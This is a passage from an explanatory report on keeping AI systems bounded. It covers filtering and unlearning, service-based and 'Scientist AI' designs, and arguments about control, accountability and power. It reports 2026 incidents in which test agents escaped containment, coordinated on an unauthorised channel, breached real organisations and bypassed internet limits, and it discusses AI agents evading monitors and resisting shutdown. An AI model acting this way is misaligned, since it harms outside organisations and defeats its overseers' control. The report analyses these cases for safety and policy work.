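| Remove abilities after training | Particular abilities, often incompletely | Later training brings them back, sometimes by accident |
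| Distil a general model into a specialised one | The range of skills copied | The specialised model started with general abilities or copied unwanted ones |
| Restrict inputs, outputs and actions | What users can request and what the product can affect | Someone changes the surrounding software or reaches the model directly |
| Instruct a general model to stay on one subject | What the model usually does | A user's prompt overrides the instruction |

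### Training on one field

The most reliable way to keep an ability out of a system is to give it nothing to learn that ability from, as when developers train a program only on chess positions.

Unfortunately, some narrow skills may need broad training. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, studied this with an artificial puzzle in which a small neural network is given a string of ones and zeros and has to work out whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Four easy tasks each used a different set of four positions, and one hard task used all 16. Of 40 networks trained on a mixture of all five tasks, 27 learned the hard one within two billion examples, while none of the 40 trained on the hard task alone did. This is probably because a network can learn the four easy answers first and then combine them, which is much simpler than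 working with 16 positions at once.

The same effect might help explain why the best models for programming are also general models. But Michaud and colleagues call their puzzle contrived, and point out that self-driving cars work without training on a broad collection of text. Developers will have to find out field by field whether narrow data is enough. Even where it is, the resulting model may be dangerous within its field, as Evo 2 might be.

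### Filtering the training data

If a system needs broad training, its developer can still leave out selected subjects. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on language models with 6.9 billion weights, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed about 8 per cent of the main training set by discarding every document that contained at least two terms from a list about biological threats. A gentler version used a small classifier in the final stage of training to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged. The classifier needed less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train the model.

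The researchers then tested the models on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. On one version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance, and filtering did not hurt their performance on unrelated subjects. The models also resisted being taught the missing material through up to 10,000 rounds of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. This was more than ten times the resistance achieved by the best methods applied after training.

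Filtering whole documents is rather crude, since an article about growing crops may contain only two sentences about hepatitis. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored near chance on questions from two sets of medical exams. Their performance in biology, the neighbouring subject, fell slightly.

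Rathi and Radford found that a model can learn to recognise and decline questions about a subject even when text on that subject has been filtered from its training data. After the same training in refusal, the model with medical tokens removed declined health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without declining noticeably more ordinary requests.

Filtering has limits, though. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to each question, the models used it well. A filter therefore offers little protection if the product can search the web for the missing information. Filtering also seems to work better on precise knowledge than on general tendencies such as producing abusive language. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), researchers also don't know how well filtering works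 when a harmful ability overlaps with a useful one, as in attacking and defending computers, or whether dangerous abilities can emerge from filtered data.

### A test on specialised biological models

Developers also filter the training data of models that are already narrow. Evo 2's developers, for example, left out certain viruses. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues examined how well this works. They trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, on about 315 billion tokens each. They used all the data for some models, and for others they removed either all viral proteins or only narrower groups of them.

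One test compared the models' predictions about the effects of mutations with laboratory measurements. As the unfiltered models grew from the smallest size to the largest, their predictions improved for both viral and non-viral proteins. Models trained without viral proteins achieved 99 per cent of that improvement on non-viral proteins but only about 36 per cent on viral ones, with a plausible range of 13 to 60 per cent for the viral figure.

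The results behind this average differed widely between viruses. In the largest model, most of the lost performance was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Predictions for the family that includes influenza barely got worse. A developer's statement that it "removed viral data" is therefore weak evidence about the model's performance on any particular virus, and a regulator should ask for results on the viruses it is worried about.

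The protection was also cheap to undo. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the largest model's performance for about $80 of computing time or less. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering in the 6.9-billion-weight language models would also cost less than $100, if a suitable dataset were available. But producing the data can cost far more. The collection that O'Brien and colleagues used, together with its tests, cost over $200,000 to produce, whereas the protein sequences came from an existing scientific database. How long filtering protects a model whose weights anyone can download therefore depends largely on how hard the missing data is to get.

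Developers may be able to slow relearning. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model with a billion weights on filtered data and periodically adjusted it to make it worse at medical text. To match an unfiltered model on that text, this model needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning data as a model trained with filtering alone. This is only an encouraging early result, because the experiment used a small model and covered only medicine.

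### Removing abilities later, and distillation

Removing an ability from a finished model is harder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes the view that safety training often adds a "wrapper" that suppresses an ability without eliminating it. O'Brien and colleagues found good evidence for this when they tested circuit breaking, a method that scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous material. At first it worked about as well as filtering, and it even stopped models from using dangerous information in a passage they were given. But its effect quickly disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. The same fine-tuning didn't give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked.

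A company that buys a model and adapts it could undo a safeguard by accident while training the model on its own manuals. Filtering and circuit breaking together gave the best protection in most tests, but no combination withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents.

Another approach is pruning, which deletes parts of a network that the wanted task doesn't need. Michaud and colleagues found that networks often use the same parts for several skills. They pruned networks as far as they could while keeping one skill recoverable, but a little extra training often brought back some of a skill they had meant to remove. Pruning worked better when they first trained the network to concentrate the wanted skill in fewer parts.

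Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to reproduce a larger model's outputs, and a developer can limit that training to one job. A hospital supplier could have a general model label thousands of referral letters as urgent or routine, then train a small student on the results. If the student starts with random weights and can output only those two labels, it has little opportunity to learn anything else. To save time, the supplier might instead start from a small general model, but then the student may keep abilities that have nothing to do with referrals. A regulator should therefore ask which weights the student started from and what the supplier trained it to do.

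Michaud and colleagues tentatively found that pruning produced better small, narrow models than distillation did. But they compared performance, and a pruned model starts with all the original's abilities. For assurance that a model is bounded, a distilled model that starts from random weights seems preferable, even if it is somewhat less accurate. Rathi and Radford cite research in which a new model, distilled from one that had undergone unlearning, performed as well as a model trained only on harmless data.

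### Restricting the product and instructing the model

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and limit the system's inputs, outputs and actions. The hospital in the earlier example accepted only "bleed" or "no bleed" from a general model. Each answer carries at most one bit of information, so it would be impractical to get a legal opinion or a chemical recipe out of the system. A form with a free-text box is a much weaker restriction, because a page of text can contain almost anything.

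Restrictions on actions work in a similar way. If the product has no access to the hospital's email or prescription system, a clever prompt can't make it send a message or order a drug. Engineers can check these limits by reading ordinary program code and testing the permissions, which is far easier than inspecting billions of weights. But the limits apply only to the finished product, so they don't restrict the same model if an employee connects it to another program. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that even an isolated system can affect the world through the people who read its answers.

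Merely instructing a general model, as the bank did with its chatbot, gives the least assurance, because the model may follow the user's text instead. It is sensible to instruct the chatbot to discuss only bank accounts, but the model keeps its other abilities, so Relins and Birks would still class the product as general-purpose.

### Comprehensive AI Services

Most demand for general AI comes from people who want many different things done, and a single bounded product can't meet that demand. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that a large collection of services could meet it without any one system acting as a general agent. He called this design Comprehensive AI Services.

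A service, in Drexler's sense, performs a task with limited resources in a limited time. His main example is translation, where the system receives a text, produces a translation and is then finished. An excellent translator might need to know a lot of history, psychology and chemistry. Drexler argues that this knowledge need not make the system dangerous, because developers who optimise for good, efficient translation will produce a system that uses its knowledge only to translate. He would therefore limit the task and leave knowledge unrestricted, which is the opposite of data filtering.

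The services become comprehensive because some of them develop new ones. Suppose a hospital wants to translate discharge letters into a language that existing services handle badly. The work might go as follows:

1. One service interprets the request and asks whether the letters include handwritten notes.
2. A second proposes several designs, and the hospital chooses one.
3. Others collect examples, train the translator and test it.
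4. The hospital starts to use the translator, which contains none of the machinery that built it.
5. A monitoring service collects corrections from staff, and the development services use them to produce and test an upgrade.

Steps 2 and 4 do most to keep the system bounded, because people choose what to build and the product stays as it was when the developers tested it. AI can still improve quickly, because AI research is a set of tasks that services can increasingly automate. The improvement happens across the whole collection of services, so no system has to rewrite itself. Drexler concludes that a self-modifying general agent would add little that people couldn't get more safely from services. Where agents are useful, developers could build them for particular tasks. He expects people to hand over some fast tactical decisions but to keep strategic ones, where the stakes are higher and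 people have time to evaluate advice.

Drexler calls the idea "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive" in his slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019). The description has been half right. Companies sell AI as a service, but many of these services now run on the same few general models, and OpenAI and others also sell agents that plan and act across many tasks. A translation product built on a general model has a bounded task, but its abilities do not come from optimisation for translation alone, so Drexler's argument for its safety is weaker.

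A more basic problem is that the collection of services as a whole is general. Drexler acknowledges that the services could help people build dangerous agents or empower people with bad intentions. He also says researchers need to study when a collection would avoid behaving like an agent. For a drafter, the most sensitive part of Drexler's design is the services that develop other services, which the British draft bill's ban on automated AI research could cover.

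### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues propose limiting autonomy without dividing up the work. Their "Scientist AI" would explain and predict events but have no goals of its own. One part, a world model, would generate theories that could explain the available data, and the other, an inference machine, would use those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions.

Suppose someone asks whether a patient will recover within a week. One theory is that the infection is bacterial and the antibiotic is working. The system gives this theory a probability of 70 per cent, and under it the chance of recovery is 90 per cent. The other theory is that the infection is viral, with a probability of 30 per cent and a 40 per cent chance of recovery. The answer combines them:

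0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75

The system would report a 75 per cent chance and could explain where the number came from. A standard language model learns to continue text as a person might, so it can reproduce people's mistakes and deceptions. A Scientist AI would treat what people write as something to explain. If a company claimed that its drug was safe, the system would consider possible explanations for the claim, including that it was true and that the company wanted to sell the drug.

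Bengio and colleagues suggest several ways to keep an AI system from developing goals. The training target would not depend on what happened in the world after the system answered, so training would not reward the system for influencing events. Users could also ask for a prediction about an imagined world without the system. This would matter for an election forecast, because a published forecast can change how people vote. The designers would also avoid persistent feedback loops, both inside the system and through the outside world.

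They argue that more computing power would make the system safer, because its training target has a single best solution and more computing would bring the system closer to it. But the guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite computing power, which no real system will have. Experiments are needed to find out how large the remaining errors would be and whether they would matter.

The proposed system is intended to help human scientists, check the actions of AI agents, and help researchers build more capable AI safely. To check an agent, it would estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and block the action if that probability was above a set limit. This would be valuable, but an agent can make many attempts. If the system wrongly approved one harmful plan in 1,000, and its errors were independent, an agent that submitted 1,000 harmful plans would have about a 63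 per cent chance of getting at least one approved. The system would therefore need to count rejected plans and stop an agent that kept submitting plans that were rejected.

A Scientist AI would have general knowledge but bounded autonomy. It would probably be a general-purpose model under EU law, although it would fall within Aguirre's definition of Tool AI. Its status under S. 2938 would be less certain, because someone might easily modify it to meet the bill's definition of superintelligence. Bengio and colleagues accept that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and reporting the results. They would rely on technical checks, security and law to prevent this, so the design does not remove the need to control access.

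The 2025 paper is a research plan, and its argument uses no equations. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, the same year to develop the idea. The most useful evidence LawZero could provide would be a trained system whose probabilities stayed accurate on unfamiliar questions, along with the results of outsiders' attempts to find hidden goals in it.

### Testing outside the stated purpose

Developers usually test whether a product does its job, but to show that it is bounded, they also have to test whether it can do other jobs. Suppose a company claims its medical-notes product can't do unrelated work. An assessor tests it on 300 tasks drawn at random from a large collection covering law, programming, chemistry and other fields, and the product completes none of them.

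This doesn't prove that the success rate is zero. If the true rate were p, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be (1 − p)^300. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The assessor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the product would succeed at no more than about 1 per cent of such tasks. Dividing three by the number of tasks gives a quick approximation of this bound. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 tasks without a success. A single success in the original 300 would raise the 1 per cent bound to about 1.6 per cent.

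This calculation meets Aguirre's requirement that a guarantee consist of a number and a reason to believe it, but only under certain conditions:

- **The tasks have to be independent.** If the 300 tasks were really 10 tasks with 30 slightly different wordings each, the product might fail or succeed at all 30 together. In the worst case the assessor would have only 10 results, and the upper bound would be about 26 per cent.
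- **The bound applies only to tasks drawn in the same way.** It says nothing reliable about a subject missing from the collection, or about a skilled attacker who looks for the one request in 10,000 that works.
- **Guessing must not count as success.** O'Brien and colleagues found that someone could score 46 per cent on a four-choice biology test by always picking the longest answer. An assessor who used such questions would have to compare the results with what guessing could achieve, or use tasks that nobody could complete by luck.
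- **A refusal is different from an inability.** If the product declines all 300 requests, the assessor has learned that its restrictions work on ordinary requests. To find out what the underlying model can do, the assessor needs access to it without those restrictions.

Even a valid 1 per cent bound may be too high. If users made 10,000 out-of-scope requests a month, as many as 100 could succeed. That would hardly matter if the requests were for poems, but it would be unacceptable if they were for help with steps towards a biological weapon. For severe dangers, an assessor should search deliberately for failures as well as sampling at random.

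### How bounds fail after approval

Test results apply only to the version tested, and most bounded systems change afterwards, most obviously through fine-tuning. Even training on harmless text can weaken a safeguard, so the company should repeat the out-of-scope test after every round of fine-tuning, using new tasks from the same collection. The supplier of the underlying model should also have to announce any replacement of that model, so that the company knows when to test again.

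New tools and permissions can widen a system's range without further training. A search tool can supply knowledge that the developer filtered out, and a program that runs code can let the system carry out what it could previously only suggest. A company should therefore review what each addition makes possible in combination with the existing tools. For instance, permission to read patient records and permission to send email are each fairly limited, but together they let the system disclose a patient's history to a stranger.

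A planning loop is an especially important addition because it turns a model into an agent. The loop prompts the model for the next step, carries it out, returns the result and repeats. A developer can add one in an afternoon, and a regulator who looked only at the model would see no change. Adding a loop should require a new assessment, including a test of what the system does when nobody approves each step. Companies will often be tempted to skip the assessment because customers pay for work that needs less supervision.

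Combining services causes a similar problem. A service that finds flaws in software, one that writes programs and one that sends messages could together carry out an attack, even if each had passed its own test. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since twenty services can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. A more realistic approach is to forbid services from calling one another by default, approve particular connections and test each approved chain as a single system.

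The stated purpose can also grow through sales. A company might first sell a medical-notes product that drafts records for a doctor to check. A salesperson then offers it to a hospital that wants help with billing codes, and a later brochure says it "supports treatment decisions". Nobody has changed the software, but the original tests don't cover drug doses or a clinic where no doctor reads the notes. The company should have to get approval before making a new claim in a contract or advertisement, as it would for a change to the product.

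Monitoring can reveal uses that nobody announced. The company could regularly sample requests, while protecting patients' privacy, and record what share fall outside the approved purpose and how many of those the product completes. If the out-of-scope share rose from 1 to 8 per cent after an update, the company would have a clear reason to investigate. This monitoring is impossible once people run downloaded weights on their own computers, so a developer who plans to release a model openly should rely only on limits that are in the weights and assume that some users will try to remove them.

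## Control, accountability and power: the case for preferring bounded systems

Keeping a system bounded costs money and rules out some profitable uses, so a drafter who wants the law to favour bounded systems needs good reasons. Supporters usually argue that such systems are easier to control, make it clearer who is responsible when something goes wrong, and leave more power with ordinary people. The argument about control draws heavily on a 2012 dispute over whether advanced AI could remain a tool.

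### Karnofsky's tools and Yudkowsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute, a small research group that expected advanced AI to be an agent and wanted to make it friendly. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of part of that criticism, contrasts such an agent with Google Maps. The software scores possible routes on distance and likely traffic, displays the best one and does nothing more. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it.

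In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would score best on some measure, given the available data. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool displays it with its likely effects and the alternatives. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the execution, so he thought they could leave the execution out of an AGI too. He argued that such a system would have no reason to trick anyone, because it would not be programmed to bring about a particular outcome.

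Karnofsky also answered some obvious objections. If the tool needed more data, it could recommend collecting it and leave the decision to a person. It could even be part of a process that rewrote its own program, as long as the process stopped after a set number of rounds and produced another tool. He had discussed the idea a year earlier with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, in a conversation published by GiveWell (2011).

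Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that "just make suggestions" is easy to say but hard to program. Much of the difficulty is in how the system presents its plans to users. If a planning system reports that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, nobody can check this by reading the sequence, so users must either trust the system or ask for an explanation they can follow. But a program that scores its explanations by their effects can choose a terrible one. In an example Yudkowsky took from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that he will die soon whatever he does, and he takes his own life, which meets his request because it ends the disease at no cost.

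Yudkowsky also doubted that software naturally takes the form of a tool. A car's stability control acts without the driver's approval, and a trading program would lose its advantage if a person had to approve each order.

*Tools versus agents*, another response to Karnofsky, imagines an AI whose task is to "prevent human suffering". The AI comes up with two plans, one to kill everyone and the other to cure all diseases. An agent might carry out the first plan, whereas a tool would only display both, and anyone who saw them would reject the first. This is an advantage of tools, but it depends on people understanding what they approve. If a plan had 10,000 steps and only one was harmful, displaying the plan might not help much.

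Later events gave each side some support. Language models became very general while mostly answering questions, which is closer to what Karnofsky expected. But developers turned the same models into agents by adding software, which a commenter on the repost had warned would be relatively easy. Language models also lack the neutral display Karnofsky had in mind. Developers train them partly on whether people approve of their answers, so they can learn to give pleasing answers instead of accurate ones.

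### Bostrom on oracles and tools

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes four designs in one chapter. An oracle answers questions, a genie carries out one command and waits for the next, and a sovereign pursues broad goals without further orders. A tool, in his sense, is software that isn't designed to pursue goals.

Bostrom thought an oracle would be the easiest of these to confine, because it needs only a narrow channel for its answers. Its operators could also build several different oracles and compare their answers. But confinement doesn't restrain the person asking the questions. The owner of a superintelligent oracle could ask it how to defeat every rival, so both the machine and its operators would need supervision.

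An oracle might also do harm through its answers. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists several ways this could happen, including manipulating users into asking easy questions or changing the world to make it more predictable. For instance, an oracle that forecast bank failures could make its forecasts come true by frightening depositors. This is a danger only if the system chooses answers for their effects, which Bengio's proposed Scientist AI is supposed to avoid doing.

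Bostrom objects that AI tools may be less predictable than ordinary programs, which are fairly predictable because programmers already know how to do the task. If nobody knows how, the software has to search for a solution, and it may find one that meets the stated criterion in an unwelcome way. In one experiment he describes, an automated search had to design a circuit that produced a regular oscillating signal. The search produced a makeshift radio that picked up signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. Bostrom also worries that a powerful search might need agent-like planning, in which case it would be better to design an agent deliberately than to get one by accident.

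The radio example supports part of this objection, since a system with no general knowledge still surprised its designers. But that system only produced a strange circuit, while a search over business strategies could produce strange actions that affect thousands of people. The range of a system's possible outputs therefore matters as much as whether people call it a tool.

### The control argument

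The modern argument can be stated as follows:

1. People control a system only if they can foresee roughly what it will do, or can notice and stop a harmful action in time.
2. A system that is highly capable, general and autonomous makes both of these much harder.
3. Loss of control over such a system could cause severe and perhaps permanent harm.
4. Developers should therefore prefer systems that lack at least one of the three properties, unless they can show that people would stay in control.

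Aguirre supports this argument in Keep the Future Human with two claims about advanced agents. First, nobody knows how to make an AI system reliably care about what people value. Training can reward acceptable behaviour, but a system might behave that way without caring, as some psychopaths do. Second, almost any ambitious goal gives an agent a reason to gain money and influence and to avoid being switched off. He compares this to companies that pursue only profit but end up lobbying against regulation and hiding evidence that their products are harmful.

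*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that people would probably use their power to disable a misaligned system, which would give the system a reason to take that power away. Many researchers worry more about gradually losing control to millions or billions of copies of AI systems working throughout society than about a single takeover.

Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025) extends the argument to superintelligence. It defines meaningful human control by five requirements, which are useful well below that level. Applied to the software that flags bleeding on head scans, and to a general agent with access to a company's email and payments, they might give these results:

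| Requirement | Scan software | General agent |
|---|---|---|
| People can understand it | They understand the task, but not the network's inner workings | Only in part |
| People can change its goals | Yes, by retraining it on a new target | Possibly, but with uncertain effects on its behaviour |
| People can set limits on what it does | Yes, because it can only output a flag | Yes, but it may find a way around them |
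| People can override its decisions | Yes, because a radiologist reads the scan anyway | Only if someone sees the decision in time |
| People can shut it down | Yes | Yes, unless it has copied itself or hidden what it is doing |

The advantage of the scan software is that people can limit and override it without understanding its inner workings. It is not much easier to understand than a general system, since neural networks are opaque whether they are narrow or general.

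*Control Inversion* gives three reasons to think that people could not meet these requirements for superintelligence. They would be contending with a system faster and more strategic than themselves. Even a perfectly aligned system would be too fast and complex for people to control in a meaningful way. And competition would push companies to hand over decisions to such systems before anyone had solved these problems.

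One analogy for the speed problem is a chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of her growing company's rate. While she sleeps for eight hours, her staff do 400 hours of work, or ten ordinary working weeks. They may be loyal, but they can't leave every decision until morning, so they find ways to work around her. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, calls the analogy "quite persuasive". This is a notable concession because Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which is trying to build such systems.

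Aguirre also relies on Ashby's law of requisite variety, a result from the study of control systems. Suppose a machine can develop 12 kinds of fault, its operator has three possible responses, and no response produces the same result for two different faults. However she responds, the faults will lead to at least four different results (12 divided by three). To get the same acceptable result every time, she would need 12 responses. Aguirre concludes that a person could no more control a superintelligence than a fern could control General Motors. He says this "approaches a mathematical fact", but concedes that the formal results are less thorough than those in pure mathematics.

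A simple controller can stop a complicated system when one response produces the same acceptable result for many different faults, as it does in many real systems. Ashby's law doesn't rule this out. A passenger who understands nothing about trains can stop one by pulling the emergency brake. Stopping an AI system this way depends on whether the system could disable the stop mechanism and whether anyone would use it in time. The law does give a good reason to limit a system's outputs, because an operator needs far fewer responses when there are fewer things to respond to.

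The control argument is also less specific than its supporters sometimes suggest, because it favours any system that lacks one of the three properties. It could therefore justify a very capable general system that only answers questions. The case for also limiting generality rests on Aguirre's caveat that pushing hard on one property tends to increase the others. In particular, it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. If he is right, a limit on autonomy alone is fragile, and a system that never acquired broad abilities gives better protection.

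The argument is strongest for systems that don't exist yet. Aguirre accepts that agents at roughly human level might be manageable, because the world already contains many intelligent people with their own plans, but he doubts that development would stop there. Anyone drafting rules therefore has to decide how far current systems already behave as the argument predicts.

### The agents that left their tests in 2026

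The best evidence comes from tests of hacking ability. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face on 11–13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the 700 or so attackers belonged to a group of about 1,200 agents. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. METR thought the attackers were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked, and only secondarily to steal the answers.

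Anthropic disclosed similar problems on 30 July. Three of its models, including Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Malicious software that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

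Poor test security explains part of what happened. A secure test environment would have kept the agents away from real organisations, whatever they tried to do. If a company tells a model to attack practice targets and mistakenly connects it to real ones, a model that attacks the real ones may be following instructions. The Anthropic cases are therefore weaker evidence that models ignore limits, although they are good evidence that developers fail to enforce them. Developers also told the agents to hack, so the tests reveal little about how often an agent would attack someone during ordinary office work.

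Poor security explains less of the attack on Hugging Face. A chess program in the same insecure environment would have kept playing chess. OpenAI's agents found a way out, organised themselves and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. This fits the claim that an agent with a limited task may take unwelcome steps to complete it. It doesn't show that the agents wanted power for its own sake, and METR's account suggests their motives were more mundane.

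A simulation avoids the problem of imperfect containment because nothing in it is real. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra in one, and TNW describes the results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older, less capable GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had switched off OpenAI's safeguards against hacking, so the released product would probably do this less often. Two models are also too few to establish that this behaviour increases with capability.

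OpenAI had further trouble in September. Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that an agent had got past restrictions on its internet access during training and consulted an outside chatbot. According to a Reuters summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, OpenAI later shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

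A program can cause this kind of harm without general abilities. The Morris worm of 1988, a short program, spread to thousands of computers and caused far more disruption than its author intended. General ability matters when the obstacles are unfamiliar, because an agent can look for another route where a simple program would stop. The lesson for regulators is that these tests had a bounded purpose but used agents with unbounded abilities, so a description of the test would not have warned anyone at Hugging Face.

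### The accountability argument

The argument about responsibility has a different starting point:

1. When an AI system contributes to serious harm, someone should have to explain what happened, correct it and, where appropriate, pay for it.
2. If a person directs a system with a known function, investigators can compare what the maker promised, what the person requested and what the system did.
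3. If a general agent chooses its own steps, there may be no person who chose the harmful step and no specification that the agent failed to meet.
4. For decisions with serious consequences, organisations should therefore prefer a bounded system under a person's direction.

The stated purpose on which safety assurance depends also helps to assign blame. Suppose a hospital uses the scan software and a patient's bleed is missed. If the patient was an adult and the software has been missing 15 per cent of bleeds instead of the 5 per cent in its specification, the maker has a case to answer. If the patient was a child and the maker had excluded children, the hospital has a case to answer for using the software anyway. If the software flagged the bleed but the radiologist overlooked it, she does.

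Suppose a hospital tells a general agent to reduce the waiting list, and the agent cancels appointments for patients it judges unlikely to attend. One of these patients becomes seriously ill. The model's developer might truthfully say that it never designed the model for scheduling, the agent's supplier that the hospital gave the agent too much access, and the hospital that it never asked for cancellations.

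*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that AI systems remain tools under direct human control, with obligations like those of a professional adviser. They would have to be loyal to the people they serve, be open about their actions and get informed consent for important decisions. These are sensible rules for a product, but a program can't pay damages or lose a licence, so a law would have to place the obligations on the company that supplies it.

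Aguirre proposes a way to assign responsibility even when nobody can trace the fault. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and capability would face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the whole amount from any responsible company. If the cancelled appointment caused $10 million of damage and the agent's supplier could pay only $1 million, the victim could claim the other $9 million from the model's developer. The companies would then have to agree among themselves how to divide the bill.

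Companies could avoid strict liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow or passive, or that they could guarantee its safety. They would still be liable when they were at fault. Aguirre points out that the law already imposes strict liability on those who transport explosives or radioactive waste. He also wants executives to be personally liable in some cases, because lawsuits take years and usually end in fines that a large company can easily afford.

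If strict liability works, it weakens the accountability argument, since victims of general systems would get compensation even if no one could reconstruct the decision. But compensation is only part of accountability. A patient may want to know why an AI agent cancelled her appointment, and the hospital needs to know how to prevent a repeat. Liability is also little help after a catastrophe whose damages exceed everything the companies own. Aguirre accepts this, and would use regulation to prevent harm on that scale.

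A known function doesn't guarantee accountability either. Britain's Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers over money that appeared to be missing from their accounts. The shortfalls came from serious faults in Horizon, a till and accounting system with a clearly stated function. Because the managers used the system, responsibility looked easy to trace, and the Post Office wrongly blamed them. A drafter who relies on the accountability argument should also require the maker to keep records and disclose known errors, and should let anyone accused on the basis of a system's output challenge it.

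Human direction can also exist in name only. Relins and Birks give the example of a police officer who would have to redo an AI system's analysis to check it. Bounded systems reduce this problem only when their outputs are easy to verify. A narrow model that predicts which of 50,000 borrowers will default is no easier to check than a chatbot when it makes the prediction, although its error rate can be measured once the loans fall due.

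### The power argument

The argument about power is the broadest of the three, and it applies even to systems that work exactly as their owners intend:

1. Most people have some power because employers, governments and armies need their work and cooperation.
2. General systems could do much of that work and make many of the decisions that people now make.
3. The power that people lost would pass to whoever controlled the systems, or to the systems themselves if nobody did.
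4. A society that wants power to remain widely spread should therefore prefer systems that assist people over systems that replace them.

Aguirre thinks companies want AGI because it could replace workers one for one, and they expect an employer to pay far more for a replacement than for a tool that makes a worker somewhat more productive. He cites economic modelling by Anton Korinek and colleagues in which wages rise as AI takes over parts of jobs, then collapse once it takes over too much of the work.

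For example, a consultant's report might require ten one-hour tasks. If AI does eight of them, she spends two hours on each report and can finish five times as many, so her time may be worth more to her employer. If AI also does the last two at lower cost, the employer no longer needs her, and she loses her bargaining power even though output keeps rising.

The example also exposes a weakness in the argument. Ten narrow tools, each doing one of the consultant's tasks, would replace the consultant as completely as one general system. Replacement depends on whether AI can cover the whole job, and generality makes that cheaper because nobody has to build a tool for each task. Aguirre concedes that AI short of AGI would probably still displace a huge number of workers, but over years, giving governments more time to respond.

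Decisions can move to machines in the same gradual way. A military commander whose opponent uses fast AI advisers may feel obliged to use them too. The advice is good but she can't follow the reasoning, and eventually she only approves what the advisers recommend. A chief executive faces the same pressure from competitors. Both can lose authority without wanting to give it up and without a machine taking it by force. *against agents as an approach to aligned transformative ai* argues on similar grounds that even aligned superintelligent agents would probably be a kind of catastrophe, because people would lose their autonomy. Not everyone values autonomy so highly, and a patient might happily give up a say in her treatment for a cure.

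The most serious objection is that bounded tools can concentrate power too. A system that only recognises faces can help a government identify everyone at a protest. Another that only reads private messages can do the work of thousands of informers, some of whom might have refused. Both are bounded by any reasonable definition, and both make a ruler less dependent on other people's cooperation. Aguirre himself lists personalised manipulation and addictive feeds among the dangers of tools.

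This creates a conflict between control and the dispersal of power. A system that perfectly obeys its owner satisfies the control argument, but it may be what a tyrant wants. Aguirre notes that when ChatGPT refuses a user's request for a poison, it is in one sense out of that user's control. Most people would want it to refuse. A law that requires "human control" should therefore specify which people are in control and who can overrule them.

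Releasing powerful models for anyone to download would spread access but also let people remove the safeguards. Aguirre also doubts that it would spread economic power very far. Open alternatives to the operating systems of Microsoft, Apple and Google have existed for decades, and those companies still dominate the market. He suggests publicly owned or non-profit AI, payments to the people whose data trains the models, and public funds that hold shares in AI companies. He also wants AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users' interests ahead of the provider's. These ideas address the concentration of power more directly than a limit on generality, and they would be useful for both bounded and general systems.

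The power argument is therefore a good reason to worry about general systems, which could replace people across a whole economy at once, but a much weaker reason to trust bounded ones. A drafter who accepts the argument should also ask who will own a bounded system and whom they could use it against.

### Narrow systems that are dangerous in themselves

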